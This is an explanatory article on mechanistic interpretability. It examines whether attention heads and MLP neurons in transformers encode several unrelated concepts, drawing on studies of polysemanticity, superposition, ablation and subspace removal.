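# Why attention heads and MLP blocks encode several concepts at once, and whether a subspace can isolate one

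## What are a transformer's components, and what does it mean for one to encode a concept?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how such a network produces its output, based on the numbers inside it. Much of this work starts with the components built into the architecture, the attention heads and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Researchers look for the heads and blocks that process a particular concept, such as the continent a city is in, and then alter or remove them to see which abilities the model loses.

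Many heads and blocks serve several unrelated concepts, so removing a head or block to study or suppress one concept damages the others. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) point out in *Beyond Components* that most methods nevertheless treat these components as indivisible. An alternative is to remove only part of what a component computes. Researchers usually try removing a subspace, which is the set of all linear combinations of a few chosen directions. Whether a subspace can hold one concept and exclude the others is partly a question of geometry and partly one that experiments have to answer.

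### The residual stream, heads and MLP blocks

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, at each token position. The stream starts as an embedding that represents the token and its position. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads to the stream, then the output of its MLP block. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. A component "reads" from it by multiplying the vector by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, the logits also split into contributions from the separate components, apart from a rescaling step (layer normalisation) that the usual formulas leave out.

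GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by today's standards but remains a common test subject. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) lists it as having a stream of 768 dimensions and 12 layers. Each layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions and an MLP block of 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 12 blocks.

An attention head moves information between token positions. If xⱼ is the stream at position j, the head's output at position i is

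headᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √64 )

and j runs over position i and everything before it. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The matrices W_Q and W_K form the query-key (QK) part of the head, which sets how much position i takes from each earlier position. W_V and W_O form the output-value (OV) part, which determines what the head copies from there. Take the unfinished sentence "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads in GPT-2 Small that attend from the last position back to "Mary" (the QK part at work) and add a vector that raises the logit of "Mary" (the OV part). They named them name mover heads.

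The sizes of these matrices limit how much a head's output can vary. W_V reduces the stream's 768 numbers to 64, and W_O expands those 64 back to 768. The head's output is therefore always a weighted sum of the 64 columns of W_O, so it can vary in at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Equivalently, the 768-by-768 matrix W_O W_V has rank at most 64. (GPT-2 also adds constant bias terms, which shift the output by the same amount for every input.) The 12 heads of one layer could in principle write to non-overlapping subspaces, since 12 times 64 is 768, but the model's 144 heads must overlap if each uses its full 64 dimensions.

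An MLP block works on each position separately:

mlp(x) = W_out g(W_in x) = Σᵤ nᵤ wᵤ

Here nᵤ is the activation of neuron u. To compute it, the block takes the dot product of x with one row of W_in and passes the result through a fixed curve g. In GPT-2, g leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to about zero. The vector wᵤ is the matching column of W_out. Each neuron has one direction it responds to and one direction it writes along, and the block's output is the sum over all neurons. The block has 3,072 neurons for 768 dimensions, so it has no rank limit like that of a head.

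The curve g acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect single neurons to mean something. Nothing comparable happens to the individual coordinates of the residual stream or to the 64 numbers inside a head. If we rotated those coordinates and adjusted the neighbouring matrices to match, the model would compute the same thing. Elhage and colleagues say that such spaces lack a privileged basis. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the 17th coordinate of the stream stands for, so researchers look at directions instead.

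### Concepts, features and subspaces

A concept is a property of the input or output that a person can name, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also counts reusable units of information that people have no word for. A feature is a property that the model represents, and it may or may not match a concept. Heads and neurons are explicit parts of the architecture, whereas *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes features as "hypotheses about variables used by the model".

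Most work assumes that a feature is a direction in activation space, so that the amount of the feature in an activation h is the dot product of h with a unit vector u in that direction. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. They add that a direction that works need not be the only one. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the same model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

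Several directions together span a subspace. To take a subspace out of a vector, collect k perpendicular directions of length one as the columns of a matrix P. Then PPᵀh is the projection of h onto the subspace, the part of h that lies inside it, and

h − PPᵀh

is what remains. In two dimensions, take h = (2, 1) and a single direction u = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part of h along u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6), and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6). Suppose a second concept lies along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to u. Its dot product with the vector is 1 before the removal and 1 after it. If the second concept lies along (1, 0) instead, its value falls from 2 to 0.8, although nobody meant to touch it. Projection spares whatever is perpendicular to the chosen subspace and cuts into everything else.

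### Ablation, interchange and circuits

Researchers ablate a component by replacing all or part of its output and seeing what the model can no longer do. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. This is simple but arbitrary, because later components may depend on the output having its usual average size, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts, which removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. For example, a name mover's output averaged over sentences with random names still indicates that a name comes next, but no longer which one. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a single other text, drawn at random, so later layers receive a vector the component actually produces.

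An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, makes the same replacement using a value from a chosen source input. The experimenter runs the model on one input while setting part of its internal state to the value it has on the source input, and predicts how the answer should change. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which moving an MLP output from one prompt to another flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". The swap can also be confined to a subspace. If h′ is the activation on the source input, the patched activation is h − PPᵀh + PPᵀh′.

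A circuit is a small set of units, and the connections between them, that researchers think produce one behaviour. The units can be attention heads, as in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary-and-John task, or they can be features. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking that the behaviour remains.

### Four claims in one word

Saying that a head "encodes" a concept can mean that a probe can decode the concept from the head's output, that the head writes the concept into the residual stream, that the model uses what the head writes, or that the head serves only that concept.

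Decoding is the easiest to show. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict the concept from an activation. High accuracy on new examples means that a simple readout can recover the information, but it may not mean much more. A probe can do well by memorising word identities, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task in which words carry random labels. If the probe learns those too, its success is weak evidence about the concept. For example, a probe on the output of a head that only copies city names could learn which cities belong to which continent and score well on continents, even though the head does nothing with continents.

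To show that a head writes a concept, researchers must compare the vector it adds with a direction whose meaning later in the model is known. When the concept is an output token, the unembedding matrix supplies that direction. For the name mover heads, Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 between a head's attention to a name and how far its output pointed in that name's unembedding direction. They also passed names directly through the heads' OV matrices, and the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This strong evidence is available because a name is a token. The concept "continent" has no single row or column in the unembedding matrix, so researchers must first find a direction for it, and any claim that a head writes the concept depends on how well that direction represents it.

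Interventions can test whether the model uses the concept, while decoding can mislead in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects' positions flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those vectors, but patching them no longer changed the answer. In language models, too, a concept can be decodable but have little effect on the output when edited. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could recover relations between broader and narrower concepts in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, editing the directions found had only a weak effect on the words predicted.

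Amnesic probing, an intervention method from 2021, removes the information a probe has found and measures the damage to the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites later work showing that such a removal must be complete, leaving no trace of the property, and selective, leaving other information alone. If the removal is not selective, the model may fail because it lost other information. Little or no damage is also weak evidence that the model didn't use what was removed, because other parts of the model can compensate. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers together, other heads took over, and the model's margin in favour of the correct name shrank by only 5%.

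The hardest claim to support is that a component serves no other purpose, because this claim covers every text the model might process. Ablating the component and measuring one task cannot test it, so the experiment must also measure other tasks and ordinary text. The result is a degree of specificity, which is how much more the intervention affects the intended concept than others. Researchers can also survey what a head responds to. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) classified one GPT-2 Small head as a detector of repeated tokens because nine of ten features fit that description, but this leaves the tenth feature's role unexplained.

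### Polysemantic components and superposition

A neuron or component that serves several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard for neurons: two distinct concepts must each produce a large activation, and intervening on those activations must change the behaviour associated with each concept. Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity researchers observe. It holds that the model stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two, since a neuron can respond to several concepts for other reasons. For example, if two features lie along perpendicular directions that are tilted relative to the neurons, each neuron responds to both, even though the model has enough dimensions to represent the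 features without superposition.

The difference between polysemanticity and superposition affects whether a subspace can isolate a concept. A head has 64 dimensions to write in. It could hold a dozen unrelated concepts at right angles to one another, making it polysemantic without superposition, and projecting out one concept would leave the other eleven intact. If it holds 200, they cannot all be perpendicular, so removing one will also remove part of at least some of the others, as in the example with (1, 0).

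When an activation encodes more features than it has dimensions, researchers usually separate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network trained to reconstruct the activation as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary, which has more entries than the activation has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. A well-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report that this feature responds to the bridge in several languages and in images, that it reaches its strongest values only for the bridge, and that forcing it to ten times its normal maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. But SAE reconstructions are never exact. Ferrando and colleagues cite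 a measurement in which SAEs missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and an earlier one in which the missing part shifted the model's predictions far more than random noise would.

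## Do attention heads and MLP blocks really encode unrelated concepts?

Some attention heads encode unrelated concepts, and an MLP block does almost by definition because it contains thousands of neurons. The number of heads that do is less certain because it depends on which texts researchers examine and what they count as one concept.

### A head with three behaviours

One of the clearest cases is a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied it in *HeadVis* with an interactive tool that shows where a head attends across a large sample of ordinary text. Earlier work had shown that this early-layer head helps the model track line width. It attends from one newline token to a previous one and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the line's length.

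In other text, the researchers found two more behaviours. Claude's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". The tokenizer also splits long words, and the head often attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers saw.

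Tokens that look different to a person can produce similar vectors inside a head, so the head's responses to years, words and newlines might still be one behaviour. To check, Luger and colleagues took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and collected the query (the vector W_Q computes at the attending position), the key (the vector W_K computes at the attended position) and the output for each pair. They then ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on each of the three sets. A plot along the first few directions shows whether the vectors fall into groups. Years, words and newlines formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. The researchers labelled the points by simple rules about the tokens, without using the PCA, so the labels could not have produced the clusters.

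This is good evidence but not proof. PCA picks out the directions with the most variance, and the head's attention scores may depend on other directions. Luger and colleagues therefore use PCA to generate hypotheses. A more direct test, which they suggest but did not run, would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Their evidence also comes from attention patterns and activations, not ablation, so it doesn't show how much the model depends on each behaviour.

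Even the behaviour with years was narrower than it looked. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They had not seen this cut-off in the attention patterns or when they broke individual attention scores down into features. The condition that activates the head is therefore slightly different from the human label "years".

Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this head uses superposition. The separate clusters in the output are an encouraging sign that a subspace could remove one behaviour, but separate clusters don't always lie in perpendicular directions, which a clean removal requires.

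### When do several behaviours count as one?

A second head in the same model shows why behaviours are hard to count. Earlier work had called it an answer-selection head because, in multiple-choice questions, it attends to the correct option and copies its label. But none of the ordinary texts that activated the head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It was also active in a sentiment-classification function and a dialogue between two speakers, among others. Judged by these texts, the head seems at least as polysemantic as the line-width head.

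Under PCA, however, the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues then split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the attended token. The examples they examined shared a pattern in which a feature at the attended token marked some content as relevant, a feature at the attending token indicated that the model was about to produce matching content, and the head copied that content. The features themselves differed from case to case. For example, the multiple-choice feature on the attending side was never active together with the sentiment feature on the attended side.

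The head's weights also suggest that it does one general job. Luger and colleagues multiplied the feature for "correct answer" by W_K and looked for other features that W_K mapped to nearly the same direction. The closest matches were other ways of marking content as relevant, even though these features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, before the multiplication. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, they found only features about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, meaning it serves a single concept. They are not fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description of the head precise enough to test on every text.

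These two heads suggest that we can decide whether behaviours belong together by checking whether the head's weights separate them. Verbal descriptions are less reliable. For example, PCA separates the line-width head's behaviour on split years from its behaviour on split words, even though both could be described as rejoining pieces of text. The answer-selection head seems to process answering an exam question and continuing a dialogue in the same way, although the two tasks sound unrelated.

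Even a head that does one general job can make a concept hard to isolate. Suppose a researcher wants to stop the model from answering multiple-choice questions without affecting dialogue. If W_K maps the features for both to nearly the same direction, removing a subspace of the head's keys can't eliminate one feature without affecting the other. The researcher would have to intervene before the head, in the residual stream, where the features are still almost perpendicular.

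A third head attends mostly between places and people, and Luger and colleagues understood it only in part. They wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in a certain country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This happens because of the head's query and key weights. The researchers subtracted the average from each set of vectors and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses the sign. The researchers named this same-set suppression.

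On ordinary text the pattern was much less clean. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the token "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended strongly to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian nonprofit to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression would predict. Someone who saw only the tokens could have mistaken this for an unrelated behaviour. Even so, Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

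A behaviour can also be spread over several heads, so that no single head would make sense alone. In May 2026, *HeadVis* reported no confirmed example in a real language model. In October, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that the units it extracted from the weights of attention layers usually span several heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) points out that in natural language models, a polysemantic head is hard to tell from a fragment of a larger computation because nobody knows the underlying features in advance.

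### Earlier cases and the 90% estimate

Researchers knew of polysemantic heads before *HeadVis*. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, cite a 2023 case that Janiak and colleagues found in a four-layer transformer. In some contexts the head attended to the preceding few tokens. In others it performed induction, finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to whatever came after it. In computer code, it also attended from an indented new line to an earlier line with deeper indentation. When Janiak and colleagues disabled the head by making it attend only to the start of the text, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 25% on prompts that needed induction, from 100% to 4% on the indentation prompts, and from 100% to 80% on prompts that needed the preceding tokens. The model's predictions therefore depended on all three behaviours,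 though the model was tiny and had no MLP blocks.

The best-known estimate of how common such heads are comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, which covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. The researchers trained an SAE for each layer. Its input was the 64-number vectors of the layer's 12 heads, laid end to end to make 768 numbers. Each feature the SAE learned is therefore a direction d made up of 12 slices, d₁ to d₁₂, one for each head. The share of the feature that belongs to head k is the length of that head's slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

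share of head k = ‖dₖ‖ / (‖d₁‖ + … + ‖d₁₂‖)

For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the largest shares and looked at the texts that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The researchers concluded that the other 130 heads, about 90% of the total, perform at least two tasks.

This figure depends on a person's judgement of what "closely related" means. For example, the top ten features of one head in layer 5 all tracked the topic of the surrounding text. The researchers counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but they acknowledged that it could be a general context head. The answer-selection head raises the same problem. The figure could also miss some polysemantic heads, since a head's second task may not show up in its top ten features.

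Requiring all ten features to be related only slightly raises the estimated share of polysemantic heads. The researchers could interpret only about 80% of the features they sampled, so a few uninterpretable features might have disqualified heads that really do one job. If this happened often, many heads should have fallen short by just one or two features. Only eight did, and counting them as monosemantic lowers the estimate from 90% to 85%.

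The researchers also checked one head without using the SAE. The features of head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) suggested that it both copies digits, such as repeating the 8 from "Image 2/8" in "Image 5/8", and completes the random strings at the end of web links. They ablated each head in layer 10 in turn, and removing head 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks. This is strong evidence for this head, but the claim about the other 129 rests on the features and the labelling.

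### MLP blocks and their neurons

Ablating an MLP block removes thousands of neurons at once (14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta). These neurons probably don't all encode one concept, so it is more useful to ask whether single neurons do. Many researchers have assumed that neurons are too polysemantic to be good units of analysis, which is one reason they turned to SAEs.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by measuring how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" rather than "The parents is". They estimated each unit's contribution from gradients, kept the highest-scoring units and mean-ablated the rest to see whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also ablated the kept units to check that the preference disappeared.

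Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than SAE features, partly because they measured the coordinates of the MLP block's output instead of the neurons themselves. Those coordinates lack a privileged basis because W_out has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations before this mixing, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method of estimating contributions, around 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to pass both checks almost perfectly, and circuits made of SAE features were no more compact.

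The researchers then traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons for this question and selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the dataset's 50 questions.

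So neurons can be better units than many researchers thought, at least for finding a compact circuit. But a neuron in the circuit for verb agreement may also do other things, which sentences that test verb agreement would not reveal. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) used a method that allows several descriptions per neuron, and found that one neuron OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic" responds to a wide variety of concepts.

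Some neurons do seem to serve one concept. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that strongly promote words for a single concept. Removing them damages the model's knowledge of that concept. The typical single-concept neuron's effect was more concentrated on a few vocabulary words than that of 90% of randomly chosen neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

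### Narrow datasets and shared word forms

Heads can also look single-purpose because researchers studied them on a narrow dataset. Wang and colleagues identified the name mover heads using sentences like the one about Mary and John, so they could not have seen what those heads do with other text, such as computer code.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, worked from the weights, so they did not have to choose texts. They multiplied a head's OV matrix by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other, which gives a table of scores for how strongly the head would promote each token in the vocabulary after attending to any given token. They said that a head implements the country-to-capital relation if, for at least 15% of pairs such as France and Paris, the capital was among the head's highest-scoring tokens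 for that country. They tested 20 relations this way, including finding a word's first letter, forming the past tense and translating into French.

Every head they checked from earlier GPT-2 circuit studies, including the name movers, had additional functions. This supports the objection that narrow datasets hide other roles. Still, the table shows only what a head would write if it attended to a given token. Whether it does depends on the QK weights, which the method leaves out. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) provides related evidence from actual behaviour. It found that some heads attend to several relations between words, or improve translation when made to do so.

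Narrow datasets lead researchers to underestimate polysemanticity, but words with several meanings can have the opposite effect. If a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers, standard measures count two unrelated concepts, although the neuron may simply detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the two possibilities with 407 words that have more than one meaning. They compared MLP activations for four types of sentence pair, depending on whether the two sentences shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. They summarised the result as

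R = (overlap for same word, different meaning − overlap for different word, same meaning) / (overlap for both the same − overlap for both different)

A positive R means that sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. R was positive on average in all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as the model resolved which meaning applied. The four types of pair ranked in the same order in the outputs of attention heads.

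Correcting for word detectors reduces the number of polysemantic neurons by less than these values might suggest. Ait Hou and Hwa studied GPT-2 neurons that a standard measure had flagged as polysemantic. Among pairs of inputs that activated the same flagged neuron, about 57% shared a word form, but this figure applies only to words with several meanings. Their correction removed the label from between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons. They describe the correction as conservative, so the true share may be higher. Shared words also can't explain the clearest examples among heads. The line-width head responds to newlines, the ends of years and the ends of split words, and head 10.2 handles digits and web links.

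### Do larger models have more polysemantic heads?

Kadem and Zheng write that polysemanticity "appears to increase with model scale" because larger models pack more functions into each head. They give no measurement to support this, and the existing evidence suggests the opposite.

Elhelo and Geva grouped their 20 relations into four categories: knowledge, language, algorithmic tasks and translation. Among heads that implemented at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) implemented relations from more than one category. The share was 29% in Phi-2 (2.7 billion), 20% in the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 8B also had 11%, so the share doesn't decline smoothly with size. Elhelo and Geva suggest that its low share may be due to its architecture, in which groups of heads share their keys and values.

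These numbers do not show that heads in large models have fewer functions overall. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads and GPT-2 XL has 1,200, but both were tested on the same 20 relations. When the relations are spread over more heads, a smaller share of heads will have several of them, even if each head also performs many tasks that are not on the list. The models also come from different families and have different vocabularies. The test was looser for Llama, where the target token could be among the top 25 rather than the top 10, but the looser test should have made it easier for Llama's heads to qualify for several categories, so it cannot account for the lower share.

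Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Do neurons specialize more as models grow larger?*, compared neurons across model sizes without relying on a fixed list of relations. They tracked neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models, including language models of up to 30 billion parameters. Larger models had more of these neurons, and the neurons were more likely to respond to a single concept, but they made up a smaller percentage of all neurons.

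## Why does training put several concepts into one component?

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction errors, and it does not reward keeping each concept in its own head or neuron. Sometimes the error is lower when concepts share a component. According to superposition, the best-known explanation of polysemantic components, a model with more useful features than dimensions can do better by storing them with some overlap than by leaving some out. When sharing doesn't affect the error, training has no tendency to remove it.

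### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values and then restore it. The input x has n numbers, one per feature. The network compresses them into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then computes

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and b contains one constant per feature. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, is how much errors in that feature count. The result also depends on sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from a given input. Most properties of text are sparse. For example, very few sentences are about the Golden Gate Bridge.

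The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. For simplicity, let each feature be on (1) or off (0). Each is on with probability p, independently of the other, both have importance 1, and b is zero. If the network stores only feature 1, it restores it perfectly and always outputs 0 for feature 2. The output is wrong by 1 whenever feature 2 is on, so the expected squared error is p.

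The network could instead store the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only feature 1 is on, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. When only feature 2 is on, h is −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. Both results are correct. The network fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and both outputs are 0, a squared error of 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². At p = 0.05, storing both features gives an expected error of 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 from storing only one. The two errors are equal at p = 0.5, and above that storing only one feature gives the lower error.

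The reduction in error depends on ReLU. Without it, the network would output −1 for the absent feature whenever the other one was on, and the expected error from storing both would rise to 2p, twice the error from dropping one. This agrees with a general result that Elhage and colleagues discuss: a purely linear network never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

Whether sharing reduces the loss also depends on importance. If feature 2 has an importance I below 1, dropping it gives a loss of Ip and storing both features gives (1 + I)p², so sharing is better only when p is below I/(1 + I). For I = 0.1, the limit is about 0.09. A minor feature must therefore be rare, or the errors it causes in the major one outweigh the benefit of storing it.

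Elhage and colleagues found much the same behavior in larger networks. With five features of varying importance, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and left out the other three. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, and their directions overlapped. The directions of five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. When one of these features was made more frequent, the directions of the other four moved away from it. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the network represented about two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity, mostly in opposite pairs like the one above. If real models behave like this, common and important concepts should be easier to isolate than rare ones.

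Opposite pairs are the worst case for removing a subspace because the two features share a single line, and projecting it out deletes both. No choice of directions can separate them, but an experimenter could still do so by sign, for example by setting h to zero only when it is positive.

These networks only store and restore values, whereas heads and MLP blocks also compute with them. Elhage and colleagues did show that a toy network can compute absolute values while its features are in superposition, but they wrote that it is "very unclear" which of their findings carry over to real networks.

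### Do attention heads store behaviours in superposition?

An attention head moves information between positions, so its equivalent of a feature would be a rule about which token attends to which and what it copies. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan looked for superposition of such rules and reported early results in the May 2023 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which some skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. A skip-trigram, written [A]…[B] → [C], is the rule that if A appeared somewhere earlier and the current token is B, then C comes next.

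Jermyn, Olah and Henighan chose skip-trigrams that share their first token, such as [0]…[1] → [4] and [0]…[2] → [5]. A single head seems unable to implement both. When a head attends from position i to position j, it adds a multiple of W_O W_V xⱼ, which depends on the token at j and not on the token at i. A head that attends back to 0 therefore writes the same vector whether the current token is 1 or 2. It can raise the logits of both 4 and 5, but it can't raise only the correct one in each case. They concluded that each of these skip-trigrams needed its own head. When they trained models on more skip-trigrams than there were heads, each skip-trigram was spread over at least two heads, which they interpreted as superposition.

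In July, another instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) revised this interpretation. Two heads can implement a large number of such skip-trigrams without error. The first head attends from the current token to itself and raises the logit of the answer as if token 0 had appeared, so token 1 adds, say, 5 to the logit of 4. If token 0 has appeared, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the second head attends to the current token and writes the opposite of the first head's output, subtracting 5 from the logit of 4. Together, the heads raise the logit of 4 by 5 when token 0 has appeared and leave it unchanged when it hasn't.

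Trained models do not split the work this neatly. Each head takes the first role for some skip-trigrams and the second role for others, which is why the pattern originally looked like superposition. But superposition means storing more in exchange for some error, and here there was no error, so the Anthropic researchers were no longer certain that superposition was the right description. The same mistake is possible outside this toy model, because a computation spread over several heads can look like superposition just because nobody has worked out the algorithm.

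Other researchers replied with a task in which the current token, the last in the sequence, is always 0. Exactly two of the earlier tokens are numbers from 1 to 4, and the correct answer depends on which of the ten possible pairs appears, counting repeats. What a head should copy from one number therefore depends on the other number, which the head may not be attending to. The researchers called this "OV-coherent" because the difficulty no longer comes from the current token.

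A model with two heads solved the task perfectly. One head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other used the reverse order, 1, 4, 3, 2. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which implies there is no 2, so it supports the pairs 3-1, 3-3 and 3-4. The second head attends to 4, which implies there is no 1, so it supports 4-2, 4-3 and 4-4. Both heads support only the correct pair, 3-4.

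A critic then pointed out that one head could do the task alone if it had at least four dimensions. It would attend equally to all numbers from 1 to 4, and each number would raise the scores of the pairs that contain it, with a slightly larger increase for the repeated pair, so the correct answer would always score highest. The model in the main experiment had five dimensions per head and still divided the work between two heads, so a lack of dimensions does not explain the division. One of the researchers later accepted that interference between heads is not enough to establish superposition.

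Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) provides better evidence, from a toy model closer to the one with pentagons. The researchers generated random attention patterns and OV matrices for five heads. They then trained a model to reproduce the combined output of the five, followed by a ReLU, using only two heads, each a weighted mixture of the originals. The mixing weights formed geometric arrangements much like those in the 2022 toy model, mainly when the OV matrices were sparse, with most entries zero. When the matrices were dense, the researchers tended not to see superposition. The experiment shows that two heads can hold five rules in superposition under favourable conditions, but the researchers supplied the rules and imposed the shortage of heads.

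In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the same thing in an 18-layer language model. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer. Each feature could use any weighted combination of the attention patterns of the layer's heads. They compared this with a version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal accuracy, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features per token. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens.

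Jermyn and colleagues took their result as moderate evidence of superposition. It better supports the weaker claim that behaviours span several heads. Single-head features would also be inefficient if heads cancelled each other, as in the two-head solution for skip-trigrams.

### How heads come to share perpendicular concepts

Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, so the training loss depends on that sum and not on which head supplied which part. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* shows that, as a result, training can produce polysemantic heads even when the concepts lie in perpendicular subspaces. The study used artificial data for which the correct computation was known in advance.

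The data come from several small random processes, and each token encodes the outputs of all of them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) used five processes and 432 tokens, one for every combination of outputs. Nothing about a token reveals that it stands for a combination, so the model has to learn this from the sequences. To predict well, it must track what the past tokens imply about the hidden state of each process. Tracking the five processes separately takes two dimensions each, or ten in total, while tracking every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

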